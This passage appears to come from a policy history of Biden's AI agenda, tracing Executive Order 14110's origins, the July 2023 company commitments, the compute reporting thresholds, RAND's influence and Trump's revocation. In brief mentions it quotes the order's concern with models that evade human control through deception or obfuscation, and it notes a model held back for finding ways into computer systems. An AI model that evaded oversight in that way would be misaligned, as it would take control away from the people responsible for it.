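Biden used the comparison to argue for acting early. In the same April remarks he said that protections should be part of AI systems from the start, so that nobody would "have to go back to do it". Adding protections later is hard once a product has hundreds of millions of users and the company's income depends on the harmful feature. For instance, a rule against collecting children's data costs a company little before it has built an advertising business on that data. Afterwards, the company has a strong reason to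 fight the rule and plenty of money to do so.

The comparison with social media also let Biden talk about AI without predicting anything. Parents could understand his point about a technology that had got ahead of the rules without understanding language models. Raw Story's *President Biden visits Bay Area, uses social media as cautionary tale* (2023), a republished Bay Area News Group article, described him as calling for federal laws to protect Americans from AI. That slightly overstates his request that day, which was for the same privacy legislation he had urged Congress to pass in April.

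The comparison with social media is less useful for deciding what to do. Biden's main demand was that companies make sure AI is safe before releasing it, but a test before release might not have caught much of what went wrong with social media. Some of the trouble came later, when huge numbers of people had joined and companies had learned how to keep them scrolling. If AI is similar, governments also need to watch products after their release and be able to force changes.

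The comparison with social media fits loss of control even less well. Congress could still pass a privacy law years late, though the delay would do some harm, because social media companies remain subject to the law. People who fear losing control of AI worry that the loss might be irreversible. That would make the case for acting early much stronger, but Biden didn't make this argument in any of the speeches in the table.

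By the signing, he had replaced the comparison with a direct accusation that AI was already making social media more addictive by using teenagers' personal data to identify what would keep them "glued to their device".

### Scripts, asides and fundraisers

The White House released parts of the United Nations speech as *Excerpts of Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by President Joe Biden* (2023), so he had a script for that speech. In the transcripts of his other remarks, a sentence that he repeated almost word for word months later probably came from a speechwriter. Sudden corrections and the phrases "quite frankly" and "not a joke" usually mean that he was speaking off script.

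By that test, nearly all the specific dangers he named were in the script. His asides were mostly about how astonishing AI was and how fast it was moving. In June he said that the next 10 years would bring more technological change than the last 50. In July he added "or even in the next few years" and called this "an astounding revelation to me, quite frankly". In October he said "the next 10, maybe the next 5".

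Fakes were the main exception. At the signing, Biden interrupted a passage on voice cloning to say that he had watched a fake of himself and thought, "When the hell did I say that?" He then began to say that a cloned voice could fool "your family" and changed it to "fool you". Presumably the script said "your family" and he changed it because of the fake he had seen. "I swear to God," he said. "Take a look at it. It's mind-blowing."

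The Academy remark also sounds improvised. That makes it weaker evidence about who met whom, since no aide had checked the wording, but better evidence that the scientists' worry had stuck with him, since he raised it without prompting. The same goes for his comment in September about the "vast differences" among AI's leading figures over its dangers. He made no comparable aside about algorithmic discrimination in these speeches, although his administration had worked on it the longest. Perhaps it interested him less, or he had no good story about it.

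Biden seems to have said little about AI at fundraisers, where he might have spoken more frankly, since he rambled and often told donors that he was keeping them too long. The official subject lists for his *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Los Gatos, California* (2023) and *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Atherton, California* (2023) don't include AI, even though Microsoft's Kevin Scott hosted the Los Gatos reception.

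The subject lists for Biden's *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Chevy Chase, Maryland* (2023), on 27 June, and *Remarks at a Campaign Reception in Freeport, Maine* (2023), a month later, include the heading "Artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". That heading could refer to a single sentence, or to one about some other technology. Most of the Freeport speech was about Maine, manufacturing, his family and foreign policy.

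After he signed the order, Biden returned to the podium and told the businesses in the room that they had been "incredibly responsible". He also thanked them for "educating us on this as well", which he had asked the four company chiefs to do in May.

### His last months in office

Biden ended his final speech to the United Nations, on 24 September 2024, with AI, according to the Miller Center's introduction to Biden's *Address before the 79th United Nations General Assembly* (2024). His list of dangers was shorter and grimmer than before, running "from deep fakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons", as quoted in International Business Times' *Biden Warns Of AI 'Risks' During Final Speech To UN General Assembly*. He now expected the great technological change to come in the next two to 10 years. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Presses World Leaders to Counter AI’s Most Extreme Risks*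 (2024) reported that he also expected AI to change how nations wage war. Most of these dangers came from people misusing AI, not from AI acting on its own.

In a foreign policy speech on 13 January 2025, Biden counted American leadership in AI among his achievements, according to *Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken* (2025). He also asked the next administration to carry on his work in two areas, AI and climate. Michigan Public's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025) called the choice "somewhat surprising". Less than two years earlier, he had told donors that climate was the only existential threat. He still didn't call AI existential, but he now put it alongside climate.

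Two days later, Biden gave his farewell address from the Oval Office, published as *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (2025). At the signing he had called AI the most consequential technology of our time, and now he added "perhaps of all time". News Photos Features' *President Biden Uses Farewell Address to Warn of Rising Oligarchy* quotes his warning that without safeguards AI could threaten people's rights, privacy and way of life, "how we work, and how we protect our nation". He also said that "America, not China, must lead the world in the development of AI", according to California Insider's *In Farewell Address, Biden Touts Achievements, Warns of Tech Industrial Complex* (2025).

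By his farewell address, Biden's tone toward the technology industry had changed much more than his list of dangers, and he was worried about the industry's power as well as its products. President Eisenhower had warned of a military-industrial complex in his 1961 farewell address, and CBS News reported that Biden was "equally concerned" about a "tech industrial complex". Biden complained that social media companies were giving up on fact-checking and that lies told "for power and for profit" were smothering the truth. In 2023 he had said that people must govern AI so that it wouldn't govern them, and in the farewell he said that in the age of AI it was more important than ever that "the people must govern".

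## How his concern was turned into instructions and an executive order

Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said that Biden told him to move on AI faster than the government normally does. He quoted Biden to two news organizations, in slightly different words, the week Biden signed the executive order. In Boak and O'Brien's report in Fortune, Biden says, "We can't move at a normal government pace," and wants his staff to move at least as fast as the technology. In NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy*, Biden adds that a normal private-sector pace would also be too slow, and that "we need to pull every lever we can". Zients was probably quoting from memory, or Biden said it more than once. Neither report includes the date of the instruction, so it is unclear whether it started the rush or endorsed one already under way.

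Biden's instruction is harder to date than the staff work, but by June his staff were acting as if they had received it. In *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs*, Boak (2023) reported on 20 June that Zients's office was preparing a set of federal actions for the coming weeks. By then, senior officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week, on top of the agencies' daily work.

An unnamed senior official told NBC News that the chatbot demonstration in April had "deepened his conviction" to move fast, which implies that Biden already had that conviction. NBC's account was published months before Prabhakar's and describes much the same requests to the chatbot, so it supports her memory, unless she was the official. A White House official told Good Morning America that Biden saw AI-made images of himself and his dog as part of an April "lesson in AI", and that he was shown deepfake videos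 of himself. If the official was right, then before most of the policy work began, Biden had already seen some of the fakes that alarmed him.

The way Biden dealt with his staff may have mattered as much as any instruction. In his 2025 interview with the House Oversight Committee, Bruce Reed said Biden would "pummel" aides with questions until he found the limits of their knowledge, so he knew whether to trust their advice. Biden also told them to phone their mothers, read a proposal aloud and see whether it made sense. Aides who expect such questioning prepare more thoroughly, but Reed's account doesn't show which proposals Biden wanted.

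### The July commitments

The first result was a set of promises from companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They agreed to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-made sound and images, to publish what their models could and couldn't do, and to study risks such as bias. Eight more companies joined in September.

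Promises suited the White House because it wanted to act quickly. A president generally can't make a private company test a product unless Congress has given him the power, and passing a law can take years, while the companies could agree in weeks. But nobody could punish a company for breaking its promise. Where the text mentioned particular models, it also covered only future ones more powerful than the best then available, so the companies didn't have to change the products they were already selling.

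Biden announced the commitments, but little is known about what he contributed to them. Officials were already seeking the commitments when he met the critics in San Francisco, and the companies had their own reasons to agree. Agreeing let them look responsible and gave them a say in the wording of promises that later became a starting point for binding rules.

### Barack Obama's part

Biden also asked Barack Obama for help. Aides to both men told NBC News that the two talked about AI by phone in June and agreed that the government should act quickly. Biden then asked Obama to work with his team, and they discussed AI again over lunch at the White House. (Good Morning America reported that the June conversation took place over lunch.) The aides said Biden had never before brought in his former boss to shape a major policy.

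Over the summer and fall, Obama was in regular touch with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The two teams had about a dozen contacts in five months, or roughly one every two weeks, while Biden's own officials were meeting several times a week. Obama therefore probably gave feedback on the policy more than he wrote it.

He may have had more influence outside the White House. He spoke with company leaders, researchers and advocacy groups, and met Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to discuss regulation. Aides credited him with preparing the ground for companies to let others test their models before release. He also pressed industry leaders to think about bias, discrimination and the reliability of information, as well as national security.

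The timing limits how much he could have influenced the July agreement. Even if the phone call took place on 1 June, he had only seven weeks before the first seven companies signed up, and the White House was already trying to persuade them. He had more time to influence the companies that joined in September and the executive order.

Obama was interested in AI before Biden's aides began talking about it, and his administration published a report on the future of AI in 2016. In a statement the week Biden signed the order, Obama wrote that the people who built social media had "failed to anticipate the harm their tools could do". Biden had been making the same comparison between AI and social media since April, before the June call, so he did not necessarily get it from Obama.

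Both presidents' aides had an incentive to tell this story, since it made Obama look influential and Biden open to advice. But NBC News noted that Donald Trump was spreading baseless theories that Obama was secretly still in power, and a report that Obama had helped with an executive order was bound to encourage them. That risk makes it less likely that the White House exaggerated his role.

### Seventy minutes in October

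On Thursday 26 October, Biden gathered his aides in the Oval Office to review and finalize the order. According to Boak and O'Brien, the meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, although he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas and the election of a new House speaker.

The extra 40 minutes are less impressive because Biden's meetings often ran over. Reed later told the House Oversight Committee in an interview that Biden's daily intelligence briefing, planned for an hour, often took an hour and a half, and that preparing a speech could take as long. He said events "always ran longer" and that Biden sometimes took aides upstairs in the evening because he "just didn't want the meetings to end". The overrun still shows that Biden didn't simply sign what his staff put in front of him, especially since he had good excuses to cut the meeting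 short that day.

None of the accounts describes a change Biden made. The meeting took place four days before the signing, and by then the lawyers and departments had probably settled most of the text. The White House official who spoke to Good Morning America said Biden was involved "at every turn" in the drafting, but gave no example. The same report says Biden told his advisers to take the time they needed because the subject was so important. That is hard to reconcile with an instruction to move faster than the technology, though he may have said one in the spring and the other in the fall.

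Biden's papers may contain better evidence. Reed described a "decision book", a binder in which Biden received memos on matters such as executive orders. Biden accepted, rejected or amended the recommendations, and the signed memos went back to an official who kept a record of them. If there was a memo on the AI order, it could show what choices Biden had and which he made. The public can start requesting papers from his administration in January 2030, under the law on presidential records.

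### What the order contained

The order was the longest ever written, according to a Brookings finding repeated in Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*. It gave agencies more than a hundred tasks to finish in the first year. Most deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days, with the earliest for safety and security. Many people contributed to the order, and the table matches some of its main provisions to the people or earlier work they most likely came from.

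| Provision | Most likely origin | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on labeling and watermarking | Biden's worry about fakes; the July commitments | Press account of Biden's motive |
| Reports to the government on large models and their safety tests | Security officials and outside researchers; the July commitments | Similar proposals, and people who had worked in both places |
| Safeguards when agencies use AI in ways that affect rights or safety | The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Text of the order |
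| Shared computing power for researchers | A federal task force that began in 2021 | The task force's earlier plan |
| Easier visas for AI specialists | Uncertain; Oren Etzioni asked Biden for this in June | Similarity only |
| Action against AI robocalls | Possibly Biden's worry about voice scams | Similarity only |

Labeling has the clearest connection to Biden, because Boak and O'Brien traced it to his worry about fakes. They didn't say who told them, but they interviewed Reed and Zients for the article.

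Even so, the order addressed his personal priority in one of its milder parts. The Commerce Department had to study methods of labeling and detecting AI-made content, and the government would then use the resulting guidance for its own communications. Companies didn't have to label anything. A year later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that the department had delivered its study and that NIST, the federal standards institute, had launched a challenge to develop detection methods. Labels would help people recognize genuine government messages, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from cloning a grandson's voice with software that adds no watermark.

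Labeling also had other supporters. The companies had promised watermarking in July, and PCAST's working group on generative AI had been asking since May how people could check where a recording came from. Biden's worry probably made labeling a higher priority, though the order might well have included it anyway.

The robocall provision is closer to the scam that Biden described at the signing. Because the Federal Communications Commission is independent of the president, the order could only encourage it to consider acting against unwanted calls that use AI. No published account reports that Biden asked for the provision.

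### The duty to report safety tests

The order's strictest requirements applied to the developers of the largest models. Section 4.2 required them to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, companies had to report any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a dangerous organism. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a fifth of the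 general threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for a model, in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

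The order also described the models of concern as those that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last of these is loss-of-control risk, which Biden had touched on with the Air Force cadets but left out of his signing speech.

Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents several powers over industry, including the power to collect information from companies. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (January 2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was preparing to survey AI companies under the act.

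Republicans objected. According to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers called Biden inconsistent for using emergency powers on AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Testifying to a House committee, Chilson (2024) accepted that a president could tell agencies to gather information and manage their own use of AI, but argued that section 4.2 misused the Defense Production Act by imposing new obligations on private companies.

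The act's definition of "national defense", as the Mercatus Center quotes it, includes homeland security and "any directly related activity". A model that could help design a biological weapon easily fits that definition, but the reporting duty depended on how much computing was used to train a model, and the definition is harder to apply to a model that merely used a lot. Chilson's objection to the breadth of the rule was therefore reasonable, even if the government had a good case for asking about the most dangerous models. Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question.

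In the meantime, companies complied by reporting their test results, training plans and computing clusters to the Commerce Department, according to the White House. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter.

### Who proposed it?

It isn't clear who first suggested the reporting duty. The best evidence is circumstantial and points to RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the government.

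RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had held senior technology posts in Biden's White House until June 2022. In April 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that what kept him up at night was AI being used to develop cyberweapons and biological weapons for which there was no reliable defense (Matheny, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had worked for both OSTP and the National Security Council. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the executive order, Alstott recommended six government actions to another Senate subcommittee. The first was to require owners of large computing clusters to report them, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

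A year later Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz accused RAND of having an "outsized role" in the drafting and demanded an explanation. He also noted that Matheny was a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to report. Anthropic had announced the trust on the day of Alstott's testimony.

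The order's rule on clusters does resemble Alstott's idea, but the numbers differ. His example was a cluster with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. A leading chip of 2023 could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the format commonly used for training, so 10,000 of them could do about 10¹⁹. The order's limit was ten times higher, so if RAND did supply the idea, someone made the rule considerably less demanding.

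The testimony also came late. Biden's aides had been working on executive action since the spring, and a proposal that a witness makes in September may already be in a draft that the witness has heard about. Nor was RAND alone. Senator Mitt Romney opened the same hearing, before Alstott spoke, by listing ideas that others had put forward. They included expert testing of new systems before release and tracking where powerful chips went. (Romney added that 76-year-olds like himself could "barely use our smartphone".)

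Under section 4.2 of the order, the government requested information about a small number of enormous models. The section set no rules for what chatbots could say, so it is poor evidence for Cruz's view that the order was an attempt to control speech. The question about RAND's influence is more serious and doesn't depend on the censorship claim. People who had worked in the White House and knew its staff were recommending policies very like those the White House adopted.

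### Advisers with their own views

Ben Buchanan's appointment raises a similar question. Records that the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show how Matheny brought him into the White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. The two men used a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

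The newspaper was concerned about the Georgetown center's funding, almost all of which came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in Anthropic. Buchanan later supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic also favored.

Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that a shared connection doesn't prove a donor gave orders.

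The records concern his hiring in 2021, two years before Biden saw ChatGPT, and the newspaper's main example is chip exports, not Executive Order 14110. The records don't show that Moskovitz or Anthropic wrote any part of the order, but they do help explain its security sections. By 2023 the White House already employed people who had spent years thinking about dangerous AI, and they had proposals ready when Biden asked for action.

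Reed was another adviser who influenced the result. Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Bruce Reed* says he oversaw national AI policy in the White House. He told the House Oversight Committee that he worked on domestic and economic policy and stayed out of national security meetings, so he is more likely to be the source of the consumer and labor provisions than of the reports on large models.

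### Rights groups, companies and foreign governments

The order's many provisions on discrimination reflect work Biden's administration had been doing since 2021, rather than his alarm over fakes. The order began to turn advice from the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into instructions to federal agencies. For agencies whose use of AI could affect people's rights or safety, it called for practices "derived from" the Blueprint, including consulting the public, checking for discrimination, and giving people a human to appeal to.

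Civil rights groups and unions pushed to keep that work at the center. Boak and O'Brien reported "significant pressure" on the White House from these Democratic allies, and the American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met officials. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, said AI in law enforcement, including at the border, was one of the hardest questions inside the government. The groups didn't get everything they wanted. The order told the attorney general to report on AI in criminal justice but didn't ban police from using facial recognition.

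These groups could reasonably say that Biden's interest in AI wasn't the reason their issues were in the order. His aides could answer that without his interest, the issues would have stayed in a nonbinding document. Both may be right. The Blueprint supplied the content, and Biden's impatience made it easier to impose that content on agencies, which don't usually welcome new rules about their own software.

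The companies' influence is harder to measure. Some of the order resembles what they had already accepted in July, and Cruz claimed that it would protect "powerful and established AI companies" from competition. That criticism applies better to rules that every company must follow. Only the richest developers could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the reporting requirement applied to established companies and not to small startups. The established companies may still have preferred it to stricter alternatives, such as needing a license to release a model.

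Foreign governments affected the timing more than the content. By October the European Union was close to finishing a broad AI law after more than two years of work, and China had some rules in place. Britain was hosting a summit on AI safety that Harris was due to attend. Biden signed the order two days before it opened, which gave her something to present. He might have signed that week even if he had never watched a deepfake, because it would have been embarrassing for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, to arrive without a policy.

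### The aides' interests, and the inquiry into Biden's capacity

The evidence for Biden's personal influence comes largely from Zients and Reed, who both worked for him and spoke to reporters in the week of the signing. They had reason to portray him as a curious president who drove his staff hard, because that story made a long bureaucratic document more interesting and he was already running for reelection at 80. But they also gave him credit that they could have claimed for themselves.

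Reed's later job with Jim Steyer at Common Sense Media is a weak reason to doubt his account of the fakes and the voice cloning. The job gave him a professional interest in being known as the person who ran Biden's AI policy, but he gave the account in October 2023, while he still worked for Biden. Steyer's main subject, children, also did not become a large part of the order.

House Republicans have questioned whether Biden was making decisions at all. Their inquiry examined his mental and physical decline and whether aides had used an autopen, a machine that copies a signature, without his approval. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) says the investigation drew on 14 interviews and depositions, and calls on the Justice Department to review his executive actions. The committee considered actions signed by autopen void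 unless there was evidence that Biden had taken them, according to Fortune (2025).

The House Oversight Committee's inquiry has produced no evidence that anyone else made Biden's decisions on AI. He signed Executive Order 14110 in person before an audience, after a speech about it, so the argument over the autopen doesn't apply. Reed told the committee that he knew of no executive order issued without Biden's knowledge or authorization. Reed mentioned AI only when describing his own work, in the White House in 2024 and at Common Sense Media afterwards. In the committee's *Interview of Jeffrey Zients* (2025), Zients called the claim that Biden had struggled mentally towards the end of his term "completely inaccurate".

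Both men were defending a former employer and their own record, but they could have been prosecuted for lying to the committee, so their answers deserve somewhat more weight than an interview with a reporter. Still, the answers are too general to show what Biden understood about computing thresholds, or whether he asked about them during those 70 minutes in October.

### Revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. A hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026) cites both Trump's order and the AI Action Plan that his White House published in July 2025.

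The reporting duty was the most important requirement lost when the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had proposed a quarterly reporting rule but not adopted it, so nothing required the companies to keep reporting. The July commitments had never depended on the order and remained non-binding.

Other parts were harder to undo because agencies had already finished them. They had completed all the first year's tasks on time, according to the White House, and had hired more than 250 AI specialists. More than 150 research teams had received computing power or other help through a pilot of the national research resource that Fei-Fei Li had urged Biden to fund. The pilot continued under Trump. His budget office rewrote Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, but still required each agency to have a chief AI officer and extra safeguards for the uses that most affect people.

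The AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced at the British summit, also survived in a different form. By October 2024 it had agreements with two leading developers to test their models before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks and on helping American companies.

Testing before release became a political issue again in 2026, after Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it could find ways into computer systems. Trump's officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order on voluntary vetting of new models, and Anthropic and OpenAI indicated they were in favor. Then David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump backed off in May, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive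 order* (2026). But the idea persisted, and Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* records a discussion of an order that gives the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, a role in using early access to models to give practical advice to operators of critical infrastructure.
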